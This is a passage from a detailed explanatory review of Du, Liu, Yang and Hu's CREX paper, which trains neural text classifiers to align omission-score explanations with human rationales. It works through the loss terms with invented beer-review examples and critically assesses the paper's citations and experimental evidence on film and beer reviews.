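# Mengnan Du's "Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization"

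## Why Du and his co-authors trained networks on human rationales

*Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, by Mengnan Du, Ninghao Liu, Fan Yang and Xia Hu, proposes CREX (short for "credible explanation"), a way of training text classifiers to rely on the words or sentences that human annotators marked as evidence. The four posted the paper in August 2019 and presented it that November at ICDM, a data mining conference. On two text datasets, networks trained with CREX produced explanations that agreed more closely with the annotators. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test data did not always improve, but it rose significantly on new data from outside the test set.

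A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The classifiers in this paper are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network's outputs fit a large set of labeled examples. The trained network may predict very well, but nobody can tell from its connection strengths why it labeled a particular review negative.

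A local explanation is a set of scores for how much each part of one input contributed to a model's prediction. Most local explanations are post-hoc, meaning that researchers compute them for a model that has already been trained, without changing it. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018; revised May 2019) surveys the main families of methods. One removes or masks a word and measures how much the prediction changes. Another computes the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part of the input. A third makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple linear model to the results.

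None of these methods is wholly reliable. Gradients are quick to compute but often noisy, and masking can introduce misleading evidence. For example, covering part of a photograph with a green patch may make an image classifier more likely to predict "grass". An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model uses, and much of the case for CREX depends on it.

### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

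Once researchers could inspect individual predictions, they found that some accurate models used the wrong evidence. The CREX paper gives two examples. In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues found that question-answering models often ignored the key words of a question and based their answers on irrelevant ones. Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that relied on snow in the picture to tell huskies from wolves. A pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but is not real evidence for it is now usually called a shortcut. Du and his co-authors use the terms "bias" and "artifacts".

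Developers do not catch shortcuts with the usual test because it measures accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of examples from the same source as the training data that were not used in training. Suppose that 95 of every 100 wolf photographs in a collection show snow, and that 95 of every 100 husky photographs do not. If a developer splits the collection at random, both parts will have roughly these proportions. A network that has learned only to detect snow will then score about 95% on the held-out photographs, and a network that has learned what wolves look like may score no higher. The difference between the two networks shows up only on out-of-distribution data, which means examples from a different source, or examples altered so that the shortcut no longer helps.

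In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a small dataset that shows the effect. They joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumors, so that a network could predict the label from either. Average test accuracy was 92% over 350 random splits into training and test data. When they removed the four iris measurements from the test examples, accuracy fell to 81%. The network had come to depend on the iris measurements, but the ordinary test score didn't show this.

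The same problem affects tuning. Developers normally choose settings, such as the strength of a penalty, by measuring accuracy on a validation set, which is another portion of the original data. Ross and colleagues warn that this accuracy is a poor guide when the training and validation sets share a misleading pattern. They recommend raising the penalty on explanations until it is about as large as the ordinary error term.

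Real data can be just as misleading. Caruana and colleagues described a model for pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. This was correct in the hospital records, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and those patients had done better. More records of the same kind would presumably have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put asthmatic patients in danger. Ross and colleagues cite the case as a warning, while Du and colleagues list it in their survey under knowledge discovery, as something people learned by reading a model. Both descriptions are fair, because whether a pattern counts as a finding or a shortcut depends on what the model is for and can't be determined from the data alone. This is a good reason to ask people to mark what should count as evidence.

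### From explaining models to changing them

Du's earlier methods explained trained models without changing them. Guided feature inversion (2018) explains the decisions of image classifiers. It reconstructs a picture from the representations in a network's higher layers while learning a mask that shows where the target object is. Additive decomposition (2019) applies to recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state with each word. It tracks these updates to split the final prediction into a sum of contributions, one for each word. Both methods use the network's internal representations, and in their survey Du and colleagues argue that this makes explanations more likely to be faithful.

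Near the end of the May 2019 version of their survey, Du and two colleagues include a diagram of the field's expected progress. Explanations then served mainly researchers. The next steps were to make them more faithful and accurate, then to use them to improve how well models generalize, and after that to develop explanations suited to ordinary users. Du and his colleagues also discuss question-answering models that relied on irrelevant words. As possible remedies, they name changing the training data or introducing an "inductive bias" during training, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others. CREX introduces such a bias. The CREX paper came only three months after this version of the survey, so the work was probably already under way in May.

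The survey also contains the idea that gave CREX its name. In a passage on "credible explanations", Du and colleagues imagine an applicant whose mortgage application is rejected by a model. If the stated reasons are poor credit history and low income relative to debt, the applicant will probably accept them. If the reasons are that the applicant is single and left education after high school, the explanation is much harder to trust. Du and colleagues point out that an implausible explanation may be unfaithful, in which case the model's real reasons could be sensible, or it may be faithful, and the model may be using the wrong evidence.

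CREX corrects a network's reliance on the wrong evidence only to the extent that the explanations are faithful. Ross and colleagues say that if explanations describe a model's behavior faithfully, forcing them to match human knowledge should bring the behavior into line as well. If the explanations aren't faithful, training could change the explanation scores while the network keeps using the shortcut. In the same survey, Du and colleagues describe measuring faithfulness as an open problem and say it is extremely hard to tell whether a strange explanation comes from a badly behaved model or from a limitation of the explanation method.

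Research funding at Texas A&M University, where Du, Liu and Hu worked, supports the same conclusion. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a project on the interpretability of deep learning at the university's engineering research agency. Most of the project's abstract covers familiar goals, such as post-hoc explanation and the design of models that explain themselves. The researchers also planned to use the resulting interpretations to "promote the model performance" and to check that a model's decisions are consistent with expert knowledge. A second NSF award to the same agency, on fairness, is closer to the mechanism of CREX because it proposes extra training objectives that regularize local interpretations. These abstracts are better evidence of a shared research program at the university than of when Du and his co-authors formed their plan, for which the survey is the stronger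 source.

### What earlier researchers had done

Learning from marked evidence is older than CREX. In 2007 Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko improved text categorization using "annotator rationales", the words or passages of an input that a human annotator marked as evidence for its label. They worked with support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary separating two classes by the widest margin, and used the rationales to influence where that boundary fell. Ross and colleagues count this work among their predecessors, together with later work on images and on one type of neural network for text. They object that these methods either suit only particular domains or do not "fully close the loop" between generating explanations and constraining them, meaning that people's reasons were used in training but the model was not penalized for giving wrong ones.

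In 2018, Bao and colleagues used human rationales to guide the attention weights in neural networks. An attention mechanism assigns a weight to each word as the network processes a text, and people often take the weights as a sign of how important each word is to the network's output. This approach requires a network with an attention mechanism, whereas a penalty on local explanations can in principle apply to networks without one.

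Ross and colleagues had introduced a penalty of this more general type in 2017, and their method is the closest precedent for CREX. For every training example, an annotator may mark the parts of the input that should *not* matter. Training then minimizes the usual prediction error plus an additional term:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

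Here $x_{nd}$ is part $d$ of example $n$, and $A_{nd}$ equals 1 if the annotator marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the gradient explanation, which measures how much the network's log probabilities $\log \hat{y}_{nk}$, summed over the classes $k$, would change if that part of the input changed slightly. The term therefore grows when the network is sensitive to parts marked irrelevant, and $\lambda_1$ sets the term's weight. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant parts instead, but decided against it because a network that assigns its answer a probability near 1 can have small gradients everywhere, even on the evidence it uses, and there is no way to know in advance how large they should be.

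Their clearest test used pictures of handwritten digits. They placed a small gray square in a randomly chosen corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the square's shade depended on the digit; in the test pictures, it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test, compared with 96% for the same network on the original pictures without squares. When the penalty covered the squares, test accuracy returned to that level. In a simpler experiment with colored images, where two rules both gave the right answer, as few as 50 annotated examples were enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training step included some of them. This is encouraging for methods that depend on costly human annotation.

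In both experiments, the researchers had planted the misleading pattern or alternative rule themselves, so they knew exactly what to penalize. They applied their gradient explanations to text, using newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, but did not train a text classifier on human rationales. They also acknowledged a difficulty that matters a good deal for language. Neural networks for text commonly represent each word as a list of numbers that individually mean nothing to a reader, so an annotator can mark a word as irrelevant but can't judge the separate numbers that represent it.

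The word "credible" had a precedent too. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, presented at the KDD conference in 2018, wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally studied credibility before. They worked with linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and their application was predicting risks to patients. Medical features are often correlated with one another, and a standard penalty that favors small numbers of features may keep one that merely accompanies the outcome and drop the one that doctors know to affect it. Wang and colleagues proposed a different penalty, which treats the two kinds of feature unequally:

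$$U+\sqrt{U^2+E^2}$$

Here $E^2$ is the sum of the squared weights on the features that experts consider important, and $U$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the other weights. This penalizes weight on expert-approved features less than weight on the rest. When an approved feature and an unapproved one are perfectly correlated, the unapproved one gets a weight of exactly zero. In two tasks with patient data, the authors compared each model's ranking of features with a list of established risk factors. By a standard measure of agreement, their model scored about ten times as high as the next most credible model in one task and twice as high in the other.

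Wang and colleagues use "credible" in a stricter sense than Du and his co-authors do. For them, a credible model must also predict about as well as its competitors, and it should rely on the features experts approve only where the data support them. In the CREX paper, credibility means only that a model's local explanations agree with human rationales, whatever its accuracy. The two methods also require different input from experts. Wang and colleagues use a single list of important features for all patients. This is workable in medicine but suits text badly, because the same word can be decisive in one review and incidental in another. Annotators mark rationales separately for each text, which avoids this problem.

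The CREX paper's statement that the use of explanations to improve models had "seldom been explored" is reasonable as a description of the whole field. Ross and colleagues had also written in 2017 of "limited work" on optimizing models for the right explanation. Seven weeks after the CREX paper appeared, Rieger and colleagues similarly complained in *Interpretations are useful* (2019) that too many explanation methods gave practitioners insight into a model but no way to act on it. They proposed another penalty on explanations.

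The word "seldom" allows for earlier work, but the paper's 45 references include nothing by Ross and colleagues. Their *Right for the Right Reasons* had already penalized a neural network's local explanations where they conflicted with human annotation, and had shown that this could restore accuracy when a shortcut stopped working. The approach was not obscure by 2019. Wang and colleagues discuss a method that constrains a neural network's gradients on features believed to be irrelevant, a description that fits the work of Ross and colleagues. A reader who knew only the CREX paper would probably credit it with inventing explanation regularization, meaning any training method that penalizes a model when its explanations depart from a human-supplied target. Du and his co-authors made the narrower contribution of applying the idea to neural text classifiers, using evidence that people had marked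 in real documents instead of patterns that researchers had planted.

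## How CREX works, step by step

CREX penalizes a network for its explanations, so it has to compute them during training. In *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, Du and his co-authors require the explanation method to be faithful to the network's predictions. It must also be differentiable, so that the training software can calculate how a small change in each connection strength would alter the explanation. Finally, it must work with any architecture. They tried three: a convolutional network (CNN), which scans a text through a window a few words wide; an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network; and a self-attention model.

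### Scoring text by removing it

They chose the omission score, which is the change in a predicted probability after the removal of a word, phrase or sentence. For word $t$ of a text $x$ and class $c$, the basic version is

$$s^{(t,c)} = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(\setminus t)})$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$, and $x^{(\setminus t)}$ is the text without word $t$. If a film review has a 0.9 probability of being positive, and 0.7 without the word "superb", then "superb" scores 0.2.

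Scores can also be negative. The CREX paper takes its omission method from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which measures the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when a word is deleted. In a test sentence labelled negative, which described a film as "flat, but with a revelatory performance", deleting "revelatory" made the network more likely to choose the correct label, so the word had a large negative score.

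The omission score easily meets two of the three requirements. It is the difference between two of the network's outputs, so the software can differentiate it, and can compute it without knowing anything about the network's internal layers. It is also simpler to train on than the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, which requires taking the derivative of a derivative.

Explaining a prediction by removal is slow because every removal requires another run of the network, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Explaining a single image this way can take hours, according to Ancona and colleagues (2017) in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Texts have far fewer parts than images, but CREX has to repeat the removals every time a text comes up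 in training.

Faithfulness is harder to secure. A sentence with a word missing may be ungrammatical, and a network may react oddly to input unlike anything in its training data. This problem has not gone away: *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists "off-manifold distortion" as the weakness of evaluation measures that remove the most important features. To reduce it, Du and his co-authors remove phrases instead of single words. The score of a word becomes the average effect of removing each phrase of $m$ consecutive words that contains it:

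$$s^{(t,c)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[f_c(x) - f_c\!\left(x^{(1:t-1-m+j)} \oplus x^{(t+j:T)}\right)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\oplus$ joins the text on either side of the removed words. With $m=2$, the score of "good" in "a very good film" is the average effect of removing "very good" and removing "good film". For long documents, CREX removes one sentence at a time and gives each sentence a single score.

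Sentence removal is a sensible choice, since a review that lacks one sentence usually still reads like a review. But the evidence cited for it is weak. The CREX paper says that removing phrases or sentences is more faithful than removing single words, and cites *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2017). That paper introduced the term "omission score", but computed it by deleting single words from image captions and measuring how much the network's internal representation of the caption changed. It did not compare this with deleting phrases or sentences. Ancona and colleagues found that removal scores depend strongly on how many features are removed together, so the choice of unit affects the explanation, whether or not it makes the explanation more faithful.

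### Penalizing scores outside the rationale

The confident loss penalizes scores on text that the annotator did not mark:

$$g_{conf}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left\lVert (1-r)\odot s^{(:,c)} \right\rVert_1$$

The rationale $r$ contains a 1 for every marked word or sentence and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying the scores by $1-r$, position by position, keeps only the scores of unmarked words or sentences. The double bars denote the sum of these scores' absolute values, and the formula averages that sum over the $C$ classes.

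In an invented example, a classifier predicts whether a beer review is positive about the beer's appearance. The review has three sentences, and only the first, on appearance, is in the rationale. The classifier gives the full review a 0.90 probability of being positive. This falls to 0.60 without sentence 1, to 0.70 without sentence 2 and to 0.88 without sentence 3. The three scores are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, and the confident loss is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. The negative class gives the same total, because with two classes, when one probability falls, the other rises by the same amount.

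Sentence 1 isn't part of this calculation, so a network that ignored the whole review would have a confident loss of zero. Du et al. say that the loss has the "implicit effect" of raising the scores of relevant text, but this can happen only because training also includes the ordinary prediction loss. The prediction loss pushes the network to use evidence from the review, and the confident loss penalizes it for using anything outside the rationale.

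Phrase removal can attribute part of a word's effect to its neighbors, a problem that sentence removal avoids. Suppose the rationale is the single word "superb", the network uses no other word, and removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.40. With $m=2$, one of the two phrases containing the next word also contains "superb", so the next word scores 0.20 even though the network ignores it. The confident loss then penalizes the network for that score, although the network relies only on the rationale.

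### Removing the rationale

The uncertain loss does involve the rationale directly. It compares the original text with a "negative input" $x'$, which is the text with its rationale taken out. The authors expect the network to become unsure of the label once the evidence is gone, and they expect no remaining part of the text to stand out. The loss has one term for each expectation:

$$g_{unc}(x') = -\left|f_y(x)-f_y(x')\right| - \alpha\cos\left(e^{(:,y)},q\right)$$

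In the first term, $y$ is the correct label, so the term measures how much that label's probability changes when the rationale is missing. Training minimizes the loss, and the minus sign makes the loss lower when this change is larger.

For the other term, CREX computes omission scores for the negative input, takes their absolute values and divides each by their sum:

$$e^{(t,y)} = \frac{\left|s^{(t,y)}\right|}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left|s^{(k,y)}\right|}$$

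The results are shares that add up to 1. The cosine measures how similar they are to a uniform distribution $q$, in which every position has the same share, and equals 1 when the two match. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much weight this evenness gets.

In the beer example, suppose the negative input is sentences 2 and 3, with sentence 1 deleted. Its probability is then the 0.60 already given. Suppose also that this falls to 0.45 without sentence 2 and to 0.55 without sentence 3. The scores are then 0.15 and 0.05, which give shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The cosine between these shares and an even split is 0.89. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the uncertain loss is −0.30 − 0.89 = −1.19.

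CREX adds the two losses for each annotated text and averages over the $N_r$ texts that have rationales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rationale} = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{n=1}^{N_r}\left[g_{conf}(x_n)+\beta\, g_{unc}(x'_n)\right]$$

If $\beta$, which balances the two terms, is also 1, the beer review contributes 0.22 − 1.19 = −0.97 to the loss. A negative loss is no problem for training, since only the differences in loss between possible networks matter.

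The formula for the uncertain loss does not quite match the paper's description of it. The loss is meant to make the probability of the correct label fall when the rationale is missing, but the absolute value counts a rise just as much. Suppose the network wrongly gives a positive review a 0.40 probability of being positive, and this rises to 0.70 without the rationale. The network is treating the evidence for the label as evidence against it, yet the first term is −0.30, as in the beer example. That term also pushes the network to widen the gap by lowering the 0.40, while the ordinary loss pushes that number up.

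The first term also pushes the network past uncertainty. In a two-class task, a network with no evidence should give each class a probability of about 0.50. But the first term keeps improving as the probability of the correct label falls toward zero, where the network gives nearly all the probability to the wrong label. Penalizing the distance from 0.50 would have been closer to the stated aim.

It is also unclear how the negative input is constructed. The paper's formula multiplies the words' vectors, the lists of numbers that represent them, by $1-r$. This sets the vectors of rationale words to zero but leaves their positions in place. The printed example, "The movie is that even the most casual viewer may notice the", omits the words. The two inputs differ because a recurrent network still updates its state at a position filled with zeros, and a convolutional network doesn't process the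 words on either side of the gap as neighbors. In the beer example, a blank first sentence with a score of zero would lower the cosine from 0.89 to 0.73. Neither method is clearly safe. In their survey, Du and colleagues had called omission impractical because few models accept a missing feature, and had warned that replacing a word with zeros may introduce new evidence.

### Texts without rationales, and the training loop

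Annotating rationales takes work, so some training texts may have none. For these $N-N_r$ texts, CREX penalizes all the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sparse} = \frac{1}{(N-N_r)\,C}\sum_{n=N_r+1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left\lVert s_n^{(:,c)}\right\rVert_1$$

If the beer review had no rationale, its sparsity loss would be 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.52. "Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization" argues that simple explanations are more credible, because a prediction that depends on many parts of a text is hard to trace to a cause. But the loss favors a smaller total score, which does not necessarily make an explanation simpler. A single sentence with a score of 0.52 would have the same loss as these three sentences. The loss also doesn't account for which sentences are relevant, so it penalizes a score of 0.30 on the appearance sentence as heavily as the same score on the taste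 sentence.

The total loss is the ordinary prediction loss plus the two new ones, each with its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{prediction} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{rationale} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{sparse}$$

At each training step, the network first classifies a group of texts, which gives the prediction loss. It then classifies versions of the same texts with pieces removed, and CREX computes the omission scores from the differences. The network also processes annotated texts with their rationales removed, and CREX scores what remains. The software adds up the losses, calculates how each connection strength affects the total, and adjusts the strengths to reduce it. This process repeats over the training data.

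The three-sentence beer review requires six runs of the network at each training step: one with the full text, three with one sentence missing and two with only one sentence left. Ordinary training requires one run. The extra runs are needed only during training; the finished network classifies a new text in a single run and needs no rationale for it.

### When two sentences carry the same signal

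Removing one piece of text at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. When both are on, switching off either one changes nothing, so this method gives both a score of zero, as do gradients, even though the output depends entirely on them.

Reviews are likely to contain such repetition. A reviewer who loves a beer may praise its taste in one sentence and its aroma in the next, and a network could use either as a sign that the reviewer also liked its appearance. Suppose the probability stays at about 0.90 as long as sentence 2 or sentence 3 is present, and removing either one alone lowers it by only 0.001. The confident loss is then 0.002, which is almost perfect, even though the network never uses the sentence on appearance.

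The uncertain loss partly detects this, because it removes the rationale and leaves both off-topic sentences in place. The probability stays at 0.90, so the first term is zero. If a network used only the sentence on appearance, its probability would fall to, say, 0.50, and the first term would be −0.40. The table compares these two networks with the one in the original example. All the numbers are invented, $\beta$ is 1, and the third network also has tiny, equal scores on sentences 2 and 3.

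| Evidence the network uses | Probability without sentence 1 | Confident loss | Rationale loss, $\alpha=1$ | Rationale loss, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly appearance, some taste (original example) | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.97 | −0.17 |
| Taste or aroma, either one enough | 0.90 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Appearance only | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.40 | −0.50 |

The network that uses only appearance has the lowest loss at both settings, as it should. With $\alpha$ at 1, however, the network that ignores appearance has a slightly lower loss than the one that relies mostly on it, because of the evenness term. This term depends only on the relative sizes of the scores, and two sentences that carry the same signal have equal scores, so their cosine is 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, this advantage shrinks and the order of the two networks reverses.

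The sparsity loss has the same flaw, and nothing in it corrects for this. On a text without a rationale, it would favor the wrong network, because the network that uses either taste or aroma would have a loss close to zero, while the one that uses only appearance would have a loss of about 0.40.

Li and colleagues give some reason to expect that a real network would drift toward repeated signals, though this would need to be tested. They trained taggers on word vectors and found that one of the 50 numbers in each vector dominated almost every task. When they deleted that number and retrained, another became dominant. Deleting both did not reduce performance, because the remaining numbers carried enough of the same information. CREX also acts during training, when a network can switch from one signal to another. Li and colleagues had a method that removes several words together, searching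 for the smallest set whose removal changes the prediction. This search could find both off-topic sentences, but it relies on trial and error and would take a lot of computation to repeat at every training step.

### How much the penalties count

Du and his co-authors trained six models, one for each combination of three architectures and two datasets. They gave the rationale loss a weight of 0.05 for one model and 0.001 or less for the other five.

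At these weights, the added loss is small compared with the ordinary loss. For the beer review, the ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of 0.90, or about 0.105. At a weight of 0.05, the confident loss of 0.22 adds 0.011, about a tenth of the ordinary loss. At a weight of 0.001, it adds 0.0002, which is nearly 500 times smaller than the ordinary loss.

If the first network in the table changed its evidence to match the third's, its rationale loss would fall by 0.43 when $\alpha$ is 1. At a weight of 0.05, this would lower the total loss by as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.92. At 0.001, it would lower the total by only as much as raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.9004. A network that could gain even a little accuracy on its training data from the taste sentences would probably keep using them.

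A small weight can still matter when two kinds of evidence predict the training labels equally well, because the ordinary loss then doesn't favor either. The penalties also make up a larger share of the total loss as training lowers the ordinary loss, which is only 0.01 once the probability of the correct label reaches 0.99. Even so, these weights seem far from the advice of Ross and colleagues to make the explanation penalty about as large as the ordinary loss. The CREX paper does not report how large each term was during training, so readers can't tell how strongly the rationales influenced the five models with the smallest weights.

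## What the paper's own experiments show

CREX might have changed the networks very little with penalties this small. Du and his co-authors tested it on film reviews and beer reviews. The film classifiers labeled a review positive or negative, with 1,500 reviews for training and 200 for testing. The beer classifiers predicted whether the reviewer had rated the beer's appearance high or low, with 4,000 reviews for training and 1,700 for testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings up to 0.4 counted as low and ratings from 0.6 as high, the same cut-offs that Bao, Chang and colleagues used in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018).

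Du and his co-authors trained the convolutional network, the LSTM and the self-attention model on each task, and compared CREX with three baselines. The first is ordinary training, which uses only the labels. The second, back-translation, adds paraphrases made by translating training reviews into another language and back. The third adds the rationales as extra training texts, and is the most demanding comparison because it gives the network the annotators' information without penalizing its explanations. All reported results are averages of three runs.

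| What the authors measured | Test texts | Change from ordinary training to CREX |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from rationales (lower is better) | Film reviews | −0.29 to −0.62 |
| Divergence from rationales (lower is better) | Beer reviews | −0.23 to −0.58 |
| Held-out accuracy | Film and beer reviews | About equal |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | Kaggle film reviews | +4.1 (convolutional), +2.1 (LSTM), +0.5 (attention) |
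| Out-of-distribution accuracy | Polarity sentences | +2.5 (convolutional), +1.2 (LSTM), +0.9 (attention) |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | Beer reviews without taste and smell sentences | +0.2 to +0.8 |

Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

### Agreement with the annotators

To measure credibility, Du and his co-authors used the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Wang and colleagues had applied to linear models. The calculation turns the absolute values of a text's omission scores into shares that add up to 1, does the same with the rationale, and compares the two lists:

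$$D(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}+\sum_t q_t\log\frac{q_t}{p_t}\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the explanation's share for word or sentence $t$, and $q_t$ is the rationale's share. The divergence is 0 when the lists match and increases as they differ more. It fell for all six models, so even very small penalties had some effect on the explanations.

It is hard to tell whether a fall of 0.62 is large or modest, because the divergence depends on a number that neither Du and his co-authors nor Wang and colleagues state. Text outside the rationale has a share of zero, so the first sum divides by zero and the divergence is infinite unless the zeros are replaced with a small number. In the invented beer review from the previous section, the three sentences scored 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, and only the first was in the rationale. Adding 0.01 to each of the rationale's three entries before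 they become shares gives a divergence of 0.82, while adding 0.0001 gives 1.82.

This test also comes close to measuring what CREX trained the networks to do, since the penalties lower omission scores outside the rationale and the test checks whether those scores are low. It does show that the effect carries over to new reviews, for which the network receives no rationale. It is much weaker evidence that the network stopped using other text, because omission scores can miss repeated evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that the measure captures only the relative sizes of the weights, not their absolute sizes. If two off-topic sentences carry the same signal and score 0.001 each, a score of 0.02 for the appearance sentence gives it 91% of the total, so the network would look credible even if it relied mainly on the other two.

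It is doubtful that the comparison on the beer reviews was mostly with human annotators. Du and his co-authors cite *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, as the source of the rationales. That work used a large collection of beer reviews, but only 994 had human annotations, which recorded the aspect of the beer each sentence discussed. In its method, one network selects a few words as the rationale, another predicts the rating from those words alone, and the two learn together without human rationales.

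The CREX experiments used 6,173 beer reviews. Even the 1,700 test reviews outnumber the 994 with human labels, so unless Du and his co-authors had another source, a network probably selected most of the beer rationales. These rationales would still be useful targets, because in tests by Lei and colleagues, 96.3% of the words their better model selected for appearance came from sentences that people had labeled as being about appearance. But CREX's agreement with these rationales would partly be agreement between two networks, so the film results are better evidence about human judgment.

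Du and his co-authors also print two heatmaps, in which color shows how much each part of a review contributed to the prediction. After CREX training, more of the color falls on the relevant text, as intended. However, the film review is labeled negative in the caption and positive in the main text, so readers can't tell which label the highlighted words should support. Two selected examples would in any case be weak evidence about the typical review.

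### Accuracy on held-out reviews

Networks trained with CREX and networks trained the ordinary way were about equally accurate on the held-out test sets. This would be expected if ordinary networks use shortcuts, because held-out reviews do not expose those shortcuts. The result is also mildly encouraging for CREX, since networks that follow human evidence might have been less accurate.

The film test could have missed such a loss because it used only 200 reviews, each worth 0.5 percentage points. If a network's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited sample) is about 2.1 points. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of random differences in training but does not make the test set larger. The result is compatible with a loss or gain of a couple of points.

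The beer set is large enough for a closer comparison, but its accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Networks trained with CREX on 4,000 reviews scored between 94% and 95%. Bao and colleagues trained a network on 32,276 reviews, also to predict ratings of appearance, and it scored 87.17%. They chose equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, while Du and his co-authors do not state the balance in their data. If nine in ten of their reviews were positive, a program that always answered "positive" would score 90%, and 94% would be less impressive. The two groups may also have selected reviews of different difficulty.

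### Accuracy on new data

Much of the evidence for CREX therefore comes from out-of-distribution tests. Du and his co-authors tested the film classifiers, without retraining them, on film reviews from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and on a set of short texts called Polarity.

The paper describes its gains as relative, but the figures are differences in percentage points. On Kaggle, for instance, the attention model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 75.2%, a gain of 0.5 points, or about 0.7% in relative terms.

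The Polarity texts differ from the training reviews more than the CREX paper suggests. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, built the set from 10,662 snippets they downloaded from Rotten Tomatoes, which collects critics' reviews, but Du and his co-authors attribute the texts to the film site IMDb. Most snippets are a single sentence. They average 20 words, according to Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), whereas the training reviews for CREX average 794.

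Such a large difference makes Polarity a hard test, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts. Most of the models in the CREX paper scored between 60.7% and 65.7% on it, where guessing would score about 50%. A convolutional network that Kim trained on these snippets reached 81.5%. The models trained on full reviews evidently did poorly on very short texts, and a method could improve that without removing any shortcut. A network might favor one label when a text contains little evidence, and a small change in this tendency could raise accuracy by a point or two. Some errors are also unavoidable, because each snippet has the label of the review it came from, and a critic may praise one thing about a film in a negative review.

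Random variation between training runs is another reason for caution. Du and his co-authors give averages over three runs but not the spread, so readers can't see whether the runs agreed. For comparison, Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a similar convolutional network on the Polarity snippets and repeated the whole procedure 100 times, changing only random elements such as the starting connection strengths. The accuracy ranged from 80.69% to 81.56%, even though each figure was already an average over ten networks. Judging roughly from that range, the difference between two averages of three runs would typically vary by 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points through chance alone. Networks tested on unfamiliar kinds of text may vary more.

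By this standard, the convolutional network's gains of 4.1 and 2.5 points are very unlikely to be due to chance variation in training, and the LSTM's gain of 2.1 points on Kaggle is fairly convincing. The attention model's gain of 0.5 points on Kaggle could easily be chance. The remaining gains, 1.2 and 0.9 points on Polarity, are in between. Zhang and Wallace note that most earlier work also left out this kind of variation, so the CREX paper followed common practice.

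For the beer classifiers, Du and his co-authors removed the sentences about taste and smell from the test reviews. This test addresses the question more directly than the film tests because it targets a specific shortcut, the use of praise for taste or smell to predict the appearance rating. A network that depends on this shortcut should do worse without those sentences. Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5% between ratings of different aspects, which they considered strong enough to confuse a model, so they trained on a selection of reviews in which it was weaker.

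CREX did better than ordinary training here, but only by 0.2 to 0.8 points. An accuracy of about 92% on 1,700 reviews has a standard error of about 0.65 points, which is only slightly less than the largest gain. A paired comparison can be more precise, because both networks classify the same reviews and only the reviews on which they disagree help show which is better. A gain of 0.8 points is about 14 reviews. If the networks disagree on 40 reviews and CREX is right on 27 of them, chance would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 25. If they disagree on 200 and CREX is right on 107, the gain is the same, but chance would produce such a split more than one time in three. Without the number of disagreements, the beer result is weak support at best.

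### Comparison with a simpler use of the rationales

The gains in the table are over ordinary training, which has no access to the rationales, so they reflect both the annotators' work and the penalties. The baseline that adds rationales as training texts helps separate the two. It came close to CREX on Polarity, and on Kaggle it beat CREX for the attention model, with 75.8% accuracy against 75.2%.

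The baseline that adds annotators' rationales to the training data may do well on Polarity because rationales are much shorter than full reviews, so they give the network practice with short texts. That practice would be less useful on longer reviews. Whatever the reason, a developer who already has rationales could get part of the benefit by adding them to the training data, without changing the loss or computing omission scores.

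### Whether credibility produced the gains

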